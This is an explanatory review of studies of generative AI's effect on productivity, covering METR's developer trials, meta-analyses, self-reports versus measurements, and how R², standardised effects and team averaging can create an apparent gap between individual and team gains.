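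The trial had 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large and old, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict quality standards. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, took about two hours on average. With AI allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

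The 95 percent interval for the extra time is 2 to 39 percent, so the slowdown may have been very small. Taking 19 percent longer means finishing about 16 percent fewer tasks per hour (calculated).

Even a slowdown of this size explains little of the variation in how long tasks took. The developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.59 to 0.64, so they account for about 35 to 41 percent of the variance (the correlations squared). Permission to use AI explains roughly 2 percent of the variation left after accounting for forecast difficulty. That estimate comes from the interval and the number of tasks, and it treats tasks by the same developer as independent.

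The slowdown seems to have arisen in the developers' own work, not from their colleagues. The measured time includes changes that developers made after someone else had reviewed their code, but those changes took about as long with AI as without. Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions.

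Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. Three concern the setting: the developers already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, and much of the important knowledge about them was not written down. The other two were the AI's unreliability and the developers' excessive faith in it. The researchers expect that AI could save much more time on new projects or unfamiliar code. Consistent with this, developers at the software company that He and colleagues studied gained much more in recent repositories than in old ones.

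The trial therefore shows that studies of individuals don't always find large gains. It was a randomised experiment that measured how long individuals took, and it found that they were slower with AI. But 16 expert volunteers can't represent programmers in general. "Setting" here also combines the kind of task, the kind of project and the experience of the people, so comparing the trial with the web-server experiment can't show which of these matters most.

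### Developers who don't want to work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, which included smaller and newer projects. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new developers took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Neither saving is distinguishable from zero, but the first trial's estimate was that developers took longer with AI.

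METR considers the new data only very weak evidence of how much AI helps, because so many developers had become unwilling to work without it. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to take part.

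If developers withhold tasks from an experiment, it can miss most of the time AI would save them. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10 percent of the time on six of them and 80 percent on the other four. Her average saving would be 38 percent, but if she keeps those four out of the experiment, the measured saving is 10 percent.

A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, suggests that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. It estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall, 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25 percent for the developer who gained most. If the withheld tasks were mostly ones with large expected speedups, the true average was higher than 6 percent, as METR also believes.

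Some developers were also less likely to finish a trial task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any single task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, assigned tasks, and trials in which each developer either always or never has AI. The last design would stop developers from picking tasks but might put even more of them off joining. METR has also begun to assess whole organisations. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up research at the AI company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusions against it.

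The meta-analysis also stops at the end of 2025, and many of its studies tested early versions of GitHub Copilot. Maier and colleagues added the studies in order of publication and found that the average effect settled at about 0.33 and did not rise as models improved. They suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. But the settings changed over the same period. All three studies from 2022 and 2023 took place in laboratories, while three of the four from 2025 concern open-source projects (counted from the published list). Better tools could have raised the effect while harder settings lowered it, leaving the average unchanged.

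### How the choice of outcome changes the answer

When developers in METR's first trial could use AI, they wrote 47 percent more lines of code for each hour they had forecast a task would take. A rough calculation that allows for the extra time the tasks took gives about 24 percent more lines per hour actually worked. A researcher who counted only lines of code would have concluded that AI made these developers considerably more productive, even though they finished their tasks more slowly.

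This is why Becker and colleagues used tasks that the developers had defined before learning whether they could use AI. AI can also raise the number of commits or pull requests without any more work getting done, because people can split a job into smaller pieces. Even counts of finished work disagree. Demirer and colleagues found that gains shrank from commits to releases.

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, which they call markers. Of these papers, 27 set out to study productivity, and the rest covered related outcomes such as satisfaction and well-being. The review analysed the two kinds of evidence separately, and in each the median paper used only five markers. Two studies of productivity can therefore have no measure in common.

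Studies can also use the same label for different measures. Some researchers timed how long a task took, others asked developers whether they had finished faster, and others drew conclusions about speed from interviews. Three studies looked at how long pull requests waited for review or approval. One found a significant increase with AI, one found a significant decrease and one found no significant change.

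Wittig and colleagues concluded that the studies were too different to pool effect sizes, so they compared only the direction of the results. Maier and colleagues did pool them, although a common scale doesn't make hours and commits equivalent. The effect was larger in laboratories (g = 0.73) than in open source (g = 0.01), possibly in part because AI affects the time spent on a set task more directly than it affects a project's commits.

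Both reviews also have a similar problem with the circumstances that might explain conflicting results. In the 27 papers about productivity, Wittig and colleagues found 44 such factors, including developers' experience and task complexity, but the median paper discussed just one. METR's first trial alone supplied 21 of the 44. With so little overlap, a later reviewer can't easily check why two studies disagree.

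Outcomes can also diverge within the same workforce. *Vibe Coding*, a review from August 2026, reports that in data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, individual output had risen, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster. Growth rates alone don't show whether the harm from the extra bugs outweighed the value of the extra output, since something rare can double and still be rare. But whether performance appears to have improved depends on whether a manager looks at output or incidents.

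### What developers report and what researchers measure

Self-reports make AI look better than measurements do. Wittig and colleagues classified 167 results from the papers about productivity:

| Kind of result | Number of results | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' perceptions | 90 | 71% | 17% | 7% |
| Objective measures | 77 | 55% | 30% | 14% |
| General tendencies described by researchers | 54 | 81% | 6% | 13% |
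| Statistically tested effects | 76 | 54% | 32% | 13% |

The first two rows divide the 167 results by what the studies measured. The last two divide the results by how the studies reported them, leaving out 37 given as proportions of respondents. Mixed results make up the rest of each row.

Part of the difference comes from the questions. Someone who disagrees that AI has improved their productivity may mean that it had no effect or made things worse, and researchers can't tell which. The percentages also count large and small results equally, and several results may come from the same paper, so Wittig and colleagues treat their statistical tests as exploratory.

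METR's first trial allows a more direct comparison, because the same people estimated the effect and had their time recorded. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but it had added 19 percent. Outside economists predicted a cut of 39 percent, and outside machine-learning experts predicted 38 percent. The developers reported the recorded times themselves, but they only had to note how long they had spent on each task, without imagining how long it would have taken without AI.

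Newer surveys show much larger perceived gains. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of their work in three different ways, and the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times the value without AI. METR had expected the figure for speed to be higher than those for value, because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week but gain little from having it.

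Even the figures for value may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at about 1.3 times, when developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI. However, the two groups were different people doing different work, and METR warns that most of the relevant experiments are older than the surveys, which makes the results hard to compare.

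The same people can also give quite different impressions of a tool depending on the question. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. While 86 percent were satisfied or very satisfied, around 60 percent thought it saved them less than an hour a week, or under 2.5 percent of a 40-hour week (calculated). The correlation between satisfaction and time saved was 0.34, so either answer predicts about 12 percent of the variance in the other (calculated). Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied but reported saving no more than about half an hour a week, while over 100 reported saving at least two hours and were neutral or dissatisfied.

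Self-reports could widen the apparent gap between individuals and teams, because they can measure a person's productivity but not a repository's. But they can't explain the differences in the programming meta-analysis, because Maier and colleagues excluded self-reports and still found a much larger effect in laboratories than elsewhere.

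## The view that the statistic creates the gap

Some of the gap between individuals and teams may come from the statistics used to measure it. R² and standardised effects such as d depend on how much the AI helps, but also on how much people's output varies, how many people have AI and how accurately researchers measure the work. Two equally useful tools can therefore produce very different figures.

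### An old objection to R²

Methodologists made this argument long before generative AI. King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, warned political scientists against reading R² as a measure of how strongly one variable influences another. He preferred the slope of a regression, which is the average change in the outcome when the predictor rises by one unit. The slope estimates something that also exists outside the sample, whereas R², he argued, describes only the sample it came from.

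King's small data set illustrates the point, though the AI setting here is invented. Three people use AI for 2, 4 and 4 hours a week and finish 5, 5 and 6 tasks. Each extra hour of use is associated with an extra quarter of a task, and hours of use explain 25 percent of the variance in tasks. A fourth person then joins, who uses AI for 20 hours and finishes 9.5 tasks, as the line fitted to the first three people predicts. Each extra hour is still associated with an extra quarter of a task, but hours now explain 96 percent of the variance (both percentages are calculated from these figures).

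In epidemiology, *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations* (Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui, 1986) objected to treating such figures as measures of effect. A standardised coefficient is a slope measured in standard deviations instead of units such as hours or tasks, so it changes when the standard deviations do. If smoking did the same harm in two towns, it would still explain more of the variation in health in the town where people's smoking differed more. *Standardized and Unstandardized Coefficients in Causal Analysis* also advises against using standardised coefficients to compare causes across populations.

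A small R² can also go with a large effect. *When correlations go bad* (Baguley, 2010) gives an example from American data in which height explains only 5.8 percent of the variance in earnings, but each extra inch goes with $1,256 more, which most people would consider worth having.

R² is still useful for measuring how much a predictor improves forecasts within one sample, and King accepted it as a rough way to compare two models of the same outcome. In *'Truth' Is Stranger Than Prediction, More Questionable Than Causal Inference*, a reply to a critic, King (1991) also agreed that researchers can extract some useful information from it. Problems arise when people compare R² values from different samples, as they do when they compare a study of individuals with a study of teams.

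### How much output varies

Suppose AI raises output by 15 percent in two workplaces, and half the workers in each have it. In the first, the coefficient of variation is 0.25, so d is 0.15/0.25, or 0.6, and AI explains 8.3 percent of the variance. In the second, workers differ more and the coefficient of variation is 1, so d is 0.15 and AI explains 0.6 percent. The R² is about fifteen times as large in the first workplace, although the average gain is the same.

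The group with the larger effect can even have the smaller d. *Standardized or simple effect size* (Baguley, 2009) cites an experiment on how much people slow down when they respond to something they have just ignored. Older people slowed by 86 milliseconds and younger people by 53. But the older people's times varied more, so their d was 0.58, compared with 0.83 for the younger people.

Measurement error lowers R² because it adds to the variation in scores without adding to the effect. The observed R² equals the true R² multiplied by the scores' *reliability*, the share of their variance that reflects real differences. In Noy and Zhang's study, two grades for the same text correlated at only 0.44. If AI explained 10 percent of the variance in the true quality of some texts, it would explain 4.4 percent of the variance in single grades from such graders. A researcher could raise this to about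 7 percent by averaging three grades per text (both figures are calculated).

The share of variance a factor explains also depends on the study's design. Baguley analysed one set of reading times in two ways. When he treated the times as coming from different people, the kind of text explained 3.7 percent of the variance. It explained 7.1 percent of the remaining variance when he treated them as coming from the same people reading every kind of text, because he could then set aside lasting differences between fast and slow readers. The personal baselines in the customer-support study also set aside lasting differences between agents.

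### How many people have AI

Vaccaro and colleagues found an average g of 0.53 for people working alone. The table uses this value as d to show how R² changes as AI spreads through a company. The gain in total output is based on an assumed coefficient of variation of 0.5, which makes each user's gain about 27 percent.

| Share of workers with AI | R² | Gain in the company's total output |
|---|---|---|
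| 10% | 2.5% | 3% |
| 50% | 6.6% | 13% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 24% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 26% |
| 100% | 0 | 27% |

R² peaks when half the workers have AI, because that is when workers differ most in whether they have it. Experiments usually give AI to about half of their participants. In real companies the share may be anything, so R² will tend to be higher in an experiment than in a company, even if the tool works equally well in both. Calculating every R² as if half the sample had AI removes this distortion.

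Once everyone has AI, having it explains none of the variance in output, however much it helps. Similarly, electricity doesn't explain why one office gets more done than the one next door, even though neither would get much done without it.

The same is true of how much people use AI. If each hour of use adds b tasks, V is the variance of hours between people, and E is the variance in tasks from all other causes, then

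R² = b²V / (b²V + E)

Suppose each hour of AI use adds one task, and everything else gives weekly output a standard deviation of 10 tasks. AI explains 20 percent of the variance in output if the standard deviation of weekly use is 5 hours, but only 1 percent if it is 1 hour. If everyone then moves from an average of 5 hours a week to exactly 20, average output rises by 15 tasks a week, but AI explains none of the variance.

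At some companies, *access* to AI already explains none of the variation in output, because every engineer has it. The software company in He and colleagues' study gave its engineers AI tools with no limit on seats or tokens, the units of text by which AI companies meter and bill use. But engineers with equal access can still differ widely in how much they use AI. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) tracked the tokens and commits of 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks in the summer of 2026. An engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as one at the 10th.

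JetBrains engineers made about 10 percent more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual. Tokens explain about 3 percent of the week-to-week variance in commits. This figure is the slope of commits on tokens multiplied by the slope of tokens on commits, which equals R² in an ordinary regression and approximates it here. If the engineers' token use had varied twice as much from week to week, but doubling it still went with 10 percent more commits, tokens would have explained about 11 percent of the variance (calculated). These are associations, since engineers chose how much to use AI and probably used it more when they had more to do.

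Slopes allow a rough comparison across data sets that R² doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that using ten times as many tokens goes with about 35 percent more commits when an engineer's own weeks are compared, and 30 percent more when engineers are compared with each other. For other data sets, they put the increase in output at between 40 and 100 percent. The measures of output differ, but in every case output appears to rise much more slowly than token use.

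Slopes can also be distorted, though, because noise in a predictor flattens them. Commit counts are a noisy measure of work, and when Agarwal and colleagues used them to predict tokens, correcting for the noise raised the slope from 0.26 to 0.48. Baguley also acknowledges that errors in the predictor can distort a simple slope, although errors in the outcome generally don't.

### What averaging over a team does

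How far a team's output smooths out the differences between its members depends on the intra-team correlation, ρ (rho). Suppose each member's output has a variance of 1. The sum for a team of n people contains n variances of 1 and n(n − 1) covariances of ρ. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the team's average:

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If every member has AI, the average rises by d, just as each member's output does. Dividing that gain by the standard deviation of the average gives

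d for teams = d for individuals × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The result is the same for a team's total, because the gain and the standard deviation are then both n times as large.

The table applies this to teams of five with an individual d of 0.3, close to the 0.29 in the ten-worker example. For individuals, that d gives an R² of 2.2 percent. Each R² is for equal numbers of teams with and without AI.

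| Intra-team correlation | d if all five have AI | R² if all five have AI | R² if only one has AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 10.1% | 0.45% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 5.9% | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 3.6% | 0.15% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 2.2% | 0.09% |

If team members' outputs are unrelated, giving AI to the whole team makes R² more than four times as large for teams as for individuals. The two values are equal only if the members are identical. In this comparison, AI helps each person no more in a team than alone, and the percentage gain is the same at both levels. R² is higher for teams only because team averages vary less than individual outputs do.

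If only one member has AI, the team's average rises by a fifth as much, and R² drops to 0.45 percent or less. With unrelated outputs, more than √n members need AI before the team's d is larger than an individual's, which means at least three people in a team of five. Many workplaces have fewer than this. In Dillon and colleagues' trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the median worker had one close colleague with access.

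Averaging alone should therefore make standardised effects *larger* for teams than for individuals, as long as everyone on the team has AI and the team's output is roughly the sum of its members' work. If researchers find a smaller effect in such teams, something other than averaging must be the cause.

Records from ordinary workplaces are different, because nobody has assigned AI to whole teams. Averaging then also evens out differences in AI use. If two teammates' use of AI has a correlation of ρᵤ, and AI use is unrelated to other causes of output, moving from individuals to teams multiplies the ratio of explained to unexplained variance by

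(1 + (n − 1)ρᵤ) / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ now refers to the part of output that AI doesn't explain. Teams therefore have a *smaller* R² than individuals if teammates resemble each other less in their AI use than in the rest of what determines their output.

At JetBrains, teammates were not much alike in their AI use. An engineer's token use had a correlation of 0.13 with the average of the rest of the team, which implies a ρᵤ of about 0.07 in a team of five (calculated). If ρ were 0.3, an R² of 2.2 percent for individuals would shrink to 1.3 percent for teams, even though each person would gain just as much from AI. The statistic could therefore create a gap here in the direction that people report. As the methodologists would expect, the slope did not shrink. The slope for predicting tokens from commits was 0.25 for individual engineers and 0.31 for their teams.

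When AI use is related to other causes of output, averaging over groups can even reverse the sign of the relationship between AI use and output. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) found such a reversal in American census data. Among individuals, the correlation between being born in the United States and being able to read was 0.118. Among states, the correlation between the share of people born in the country and the literacy rate was −0.526. Immigrants were somewhat less likely to be able to read, but they tended to live in states where literacy was high.

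A company could produce the same pattern by giving AI to its slowest teams first. Even if AI made every team faster, the teams that used it most could still have the lowest output. If the company started with its best teams instead, the correlation would overstate how much AI helped.

### How much of the gap this explains

The case for a statistical explanation is fairly good for programmers. In Maier and colleagues' meta-analysis, AI had a large average effect in laboratories and almost none in open-source projects, where most estimates count commits. Among the GitHub developers who adopted autocomplete in Demirer and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of weekly commits was 2.8 times the average (calculated). With that much variation, a 25 percent gain would be a d of only 0.09. In a laboratory where the standard deviation of task times was half the average, the same gain would be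 a d of 0.5. An average effect near zero in open source is therefore compatible with a useful percentage gain, although the open-source projects in the meta-analysis may vary less than these developers did.

Differences in spread explain less of the contrast between the BCG consultants, for whom AI explained about 60 percent of the variance in quality, and the Tsinghua teams, for whom it explained 3.7 percent. The consultants' scores varied less, with a coefficient of variation of 0.10 compared with about 0.17 for teams without AI (calculated). If the consultants' scores had varied as much as the teams', AI would still have explained a little over 40 percent of the variance. Most of the contrast would remain because AI raised the consultants' scores by 30 percent and the teams' by only 7 percent (both calculated). Percentage changes on a rating scale are rough, but the scale alone is unlikely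 to account for a difference that large.

The statistical explanation mostly fails at Procter & Gamble, because individuals and pairs had the same raters, a similar share of each had AI, and their scores had a similar spread. Their gains are also in the same units, so converting them into another measure can't have created the difference between them. Averaging didn't give the pairs an advantage either, presumably because each pair wrote one proposal together instead of having two separate proposals averaged.

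Chance could still explain the difference. If AI helped individuals and pairs equally, a difference at least this large would arise about one time in six (a rough calculation from the group sizes, the spread of scores and the published p-value for pairs). This uncertainty comes from the sample size, so a different statistic wouldn't remove it.

### Stanford's data on software teams

Widely seen figures from a Stanford University research group compare 46 teams that used AI with 46 similar teams that didn't (Denisov-Blanch, 2025, *How to Quantify AI ROI in Software Engineering (Stanford Study / 120k Devs)*, conference talk). By July 2025, the median gain from AI was about 10 percent.

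The group scores each team's code with a model instead of counting commits or pull requests. The researchers trained the model to reproduce the judgements of panels of 10 to 15 experts on how long code changes would take to write, how complex they were and how easy they would be to maintain. The group's web page, Stanford University's *Participate in our Software Engineering Productivity Research*, reports that the model's estimates have a correlation of 0.82 with the experts' for coding time and 0.86 for implementation time. For a single code change, the model captures roughly 67 to 74 percent of the variance in the experts' time estimates (the correlations squared). Random errors should partly cancel out over a team's work for a quarter, but a consistent bias towards some kinds of code would not.

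The gains varied a great deal between teams. In slides from another talk, *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?*, Denisov-Blanch put the gap between the top and bottom quarters of teams at 4.8 percent in April 2023 and 19 percent in July 2025. If the gains were spread evenly around the median, about a quarter of the teams had gained nothing or lost output by July 2025 (calculated). Denisov-Blanch interprets the widening gap as a sign that teams that master AI are pulling away from the rest. That may be right, but matched teams also tend to drift apart over two years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as staff changes.

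AI can also change the spread within one organisation. In a case study of a 350-person team, pull requests rose by 14 percent in the four months after the team adopted AI, but the group's own measure of output rose by only 1 percent. Code quality fell by 9 percent, and its variance became 3.6 times as large. An analyst could divide the fall in quality by the standard deviation from before AI or by one that pools both periods. Using the pre-AI standard deviation makes the effect size, d, about one and a half times as large (calculated) for the same code.

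Denisov-Blanch then looked at why some AI-using teams gained more than others. Token use per engineer was only loosely related to the gains, with a correlation of about 0.20. Teams that used about 10 million tokens per engineer a month seemed to do worse than teams that used somewhat fewer. How clean a team's codebase was, scored from 0 to 1, was more closely related to the gains, with an R² of 0.40. The score combines tests, types (labels for the kind of data that code handles), documentation, modularity and code quality.

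It isn't clear whether the 0.20 for tokens is a correlation or an R². If it is a correlation, tokens explain 4 percent of the variance in gains, a tenth as much as cleanliness. If it is an R², they explain 20 percent, half as much as cleanliness. Denisov-Blanch called the 0.20 a correlation, but he also called the R² of 0.40 "a pretty decent correlation", so he may have meant an R² both times.

Both figures are also imprecise. If each team with AI is one data point, the calculated 95 percent intervals run from −0.10 to 0.46 for a correlation of 0.20 and from 18 to 61 percent for an R² of 0.40. The first interval includes zero, so token use may be unrelated to the gains.

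People could easily misread the 40 percent as the share of a team's output that depends on clean code. It is a share of the variation in *gains from AI*, which is much smaller than the variation in output. Suppose the teams' output had a coefficient of variation of 0.5 without AI. A gap of 19 percentage points between the quarters implies that the gains had a standard deviation of about 14 points, if they followed a bell curve. If the gains were unrelated to how productive the teams already were, differences in gains would account for about 7 percent of the variance in output among teams with AI. Cleanliness would then account for about 3 percent of it through its link with those gains. In a comparison of equal numbers of teams with and without AI, an average gain of 10 percent would explain about 1 percent of the variance in output. (All of these are calculated, and they depend on the assumed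 0.5.)

The relationship with cleanliness may not be causal either. Denisov-Blanch called the cleanliness score "quite experimental". The score includes code quality, and the model that measures output was trained on judgements of maintainability, so the two measures may overlap. Teams with clean code may also have better engineers or newer projects, and He and colleagues found larger gains from AI in newer code. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) controls for such differences by comparing the same AI agent on the same tasks in pairs of repositories, built to have the same architecture, tests and behaviour but differ in cleanliness. This design can isolate the effect of clean code on an agent, but it can't show how much of the variation between real teams cleanliness explains.

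None of the four papers on the group's website covers the 46 pairs, so the evidence for them comes from talks. A later paper by Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon University, *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), addresses a related question. It studied 509 open-source repositories that had adopted coding agents. Some contained files that give AI tools information about the project, such as its coding rules, and others had none.

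The main comparison covers repositories where an agent was the first AI tool. After adoption, code complexity rose by 53 percent in repositories without such files and by 27 percent in those with them. Commits rose by 38 percent without the files and 28 percent with them, so the projects with the files did not gain more on this measure of output. Both differences could be due to chance. The difference in complexity is about 1.3 standard errors from zero, assuming the two estimates are independent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues treat their results as hypotheses for further research and warn that teams that write such files may simply have more disciplined engineers.

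## Where the explanations disagree and what would settle it

The explanations for the gap are hard to tell apart because studies of teams usually differ from studies of individuals in several ways at once. An ideal experiment would hold the task, the tool, the outcome and people's exposure to AI constant, and change only whether they work alone or together. The explanations predict different results for such an experiment:

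| Explanation | Percentage gain for teams, compared with individuals | d for teams, compared with individuals | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stands in for a teammate | Smaller, especially if teammates' skills complement each other | Smaller | Teams with mixed skills gain as much as people working alone |
| Team production absorbs the gain | Smaller if members have to wait for each other | Smaller for finished work | Teams whose members depend on each other finish as much extra work as people working alone |
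| Setting and outcome matter more than level | About the same | No separate prediction | A clear gap remains when setting and outcome are the same |
| The statistic creates the gap | The same | Different, and usually larger if everyone has AI and the members' outputs add up | The gap remains in the original units |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Averaging over members can also raise d for teams whichever explanations hold, so the percentage gain is the better test when the outcome has a true zero.

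The Procter & Gamble experiment comes closest to this ideal. It assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Exposure to AI still may not have been quite equal. One member of each pair shared a screen and submitted the proposal, so pairs may have used AI less per person than people working alone did.

### Is the effect on teams really smaller?

AI raised the quality of individuals' proposals at Procter & Gamble by 0.373 standard deviations, which is statistically significant, and that of pairs' proposals by 0.147, which is not. This difference in significance doesn't show that AI helps individuals more than pairs. Gelman and Stern (2006) warned against this inference in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

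*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, compares a result with a p-value of 0.2, which most researchers would ignore, with one with a p-value of 0.005, which they would treat as very strong evidence. These results are only 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they come from two identical experiments, the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of each result. The difference is then only about 1.1 times its standard error, and one at least that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time (calculated).

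To find out whether AI helped pairs less, we have to test the difference between the two effects. *The Cybernetic Teammate* doesn't report this test for quality, but its published figures are enough to calculate it:

- The difference is 0.147 − 0.373, or about −0.23 standard deviations.
- The effect for individuals has a standard error of 0.106. The effect for pairs has a p-value of 0.242, which puts it 1.17 standard errors from zero, so its standard error is 0.147/1.17, or about 0.126.
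- The two effects come from different people, so their errors are independent. The standard error of the difference is √(0.106² + 0.126²), or about 0.165.

The difference is therefore about 1.4 standard errors from zero (p = 0.17), with a 95 percent interval from −0.55 to 0.10. AI may have helped pairs much less than individuals, or slightly more. The differences calculated from the paper's other two regressions, which adjust for things like business unit and seniority, are −0.24 and −0.21, with similar uncertainty.

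The effects may still differ, and the best estimate is that pairs gained less than half as much as individuals. The difference between the two effects is about 60 percent of the individual gain (0.226/0.373, calculated). That share of the gain could come from AI doing a teammate's job, but the data are compatible with anything from none of the gain to all of it.

Other outcomes from the same experiment don't show a smaller effect on pairs. AI's effect on length was about the same for individuals and pairs, and its effect on the chance of reaching the top tenth was 3.6 percentage points larger for pairs, with a standard error of about 5 points (calculated).

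Experiments that include only teams can't settle the disagreement, but they show that a team's gain can be large. The Tsinghua teams gained about 0.41 standard deviations. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a gain twice that size in some teams and no clear gain in others. They divided 148 teams of three at random among five schedules, which set when, if ever, a team could use a language model. The model was the same for every team that had one. Each team had 40 minutes to design products, with 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop them, and 10 to review the result.

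Teams with AI during the search stage scored 0.83 standard deviations higher for creativity than teams without it. If half the sample has AI, this difference accounts for about 15 percent of the variance in creativity scores (calculated). Teams that had AI only during the selection stage showed no detectable gain. Huang and colleagues compared early and late access directly, as Gelman and Stern argue is necessary, and found a difference of 0.62 standard deviations (p = 0.018).

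The researchers attribute the difference to how teams chose among their ideas. Early access raised the number of distinct ideas from about 4 to about 20, which the teams then cut to fewer than three proposals. Having more ideas to choose from can help even if AI's ideas are no better than people's. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and a team always picks its best two, choosing from 20 ideas instead of 4 raises the average quality of those two by about one standard deviation (calculated). Teams with late access had already chosen their ideas. They still asked for new ones and submitted 73 percent more proposals than teams without AI, but the proposals were not clearly better.

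This may help explain why the gain at Procter & Gamble was smaller. Everyone there had to produce exactly five ideas, so AI couldn't help by supplying more ideas to choose from. But that rule applied to both individuals and pairs, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. The estimate of 0.83 is probably too high. With about 30 teams per schedule, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.74 or more (calculated), and statistically significant results from experiments that small tend to be overestimates.

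### Working together, or measuring further from the task?

Gains may shrink because people work in teams, or because researchers measure something further from the task that AI speeds up. Demirer and colleagues found that AI raises commits much more than releases, which fits both explanations because a release often involves other people and comes later than a commit.

Splitting the projects in the same data by number of contributors could help separate the two explanations. If the gain shrinks just as much in projects with one developer, working with others isn't needed to explain the loss. If it shrinks mostly in shared projects, teamwork is the more likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect because people who work alone may have less reason to publish releases.

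Alibaba's customer-service agents provide a cleaner test, because researchers measured individual agents' work both close to the task and further from it. *Generative AI in Action* reports that AI sped up service and improved customers' ratings, but did not improve retrials, the study's objective measure of service quality, which reflects whether customers have to come back for more help. AI therefore improved the conversation without clearly solving more of the customers' problems. Since the agents weren't producing work as a team, distance from the task can be enough on its own to make a gain disappear. The experiment wasn't designed to measure whether teamwork causes a further loss, so it doesn't rule one out.

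The trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot allows a comparison between shared and solitary work by the same people. Dillon and colleagues measured the time from a document's creation to its completion, for documents that the worker edited more than anyone else did. If teamwork absorbs individual gains, AI should save less time on documents that colleagues also edit. The trial found the opposite:

| Type of document | Average time to complete before the trial | Effect of being offered Copilot | Standard error |
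|---|---|---|---|
| Also edited by a colleague | 288 hours | −42 hours | 16 |
| Not edited by a colleague | 158 hours | +0.6 hours | 8 |

The time to complete shared documents fell by about 14 percent, and the two effects differ by about 2.4 standard errors (both figures are calculated, the second assuming that the estimates are independent). Dillon and colleagues suggest that shared documents take longer, which leaves more room for savings, and that people may be more comfortable using AI to keep up with colleagues' edits than to draft text.

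This is some of the better evidence against the idea that working with others always reduces the gain, but it has two weaknesses. The hours cover everything from start to finish, including time when nobody was working on the document. Copilot also increased the number of shared documents by about 9 percent (calculated). If the extra documents were short, the average time would have fallen even if nobody worked faster.

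### Giving AI to whole teams for months

Teams may gain little because only a few of their members have AI, or because they haven't had time to change how they work. To test this, a company would have to give AI to every member of randomly chosen teams, leave other teams without it for several months, and measure what each team finishes. No published field trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

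Dillon and colleagues looked for a team effect by splitting workers according to the share of their close colleagues who had Copilot. Being offered Copilot cut time spent on email by 1.43 hours a week for workers with an above-median share and by 1.16 hours for the rest. Time in meetings hardly changed in either group, and none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. But even in the group with the higher share, only 37 percent of close colleagues had access on average. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment may have been unable to detect effects on teams.

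Two of the GitHub Copilot trials in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, run in 2022 and 2023, assigned whole teams. The Microsoft trial assigned 1,130 developers by team, with an average of 6.2 people per team, and another 616 individually. The other trial, at an anonymous manufacturer, assigned all 3,054 of the company's developers by team and gave some teams access six weeks before others.

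These trials don't show what happens when a whole team uses AI. The researchers counted each developer's pull requests, not the team's finished work, and many developers ignored the offer. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of those offered Copilot signed up, or about one person for every two teams (calculated). At the manufacturer, the estimated gain for developers who used Copilot was 54 percent, with a standard error of 43 percentage points.

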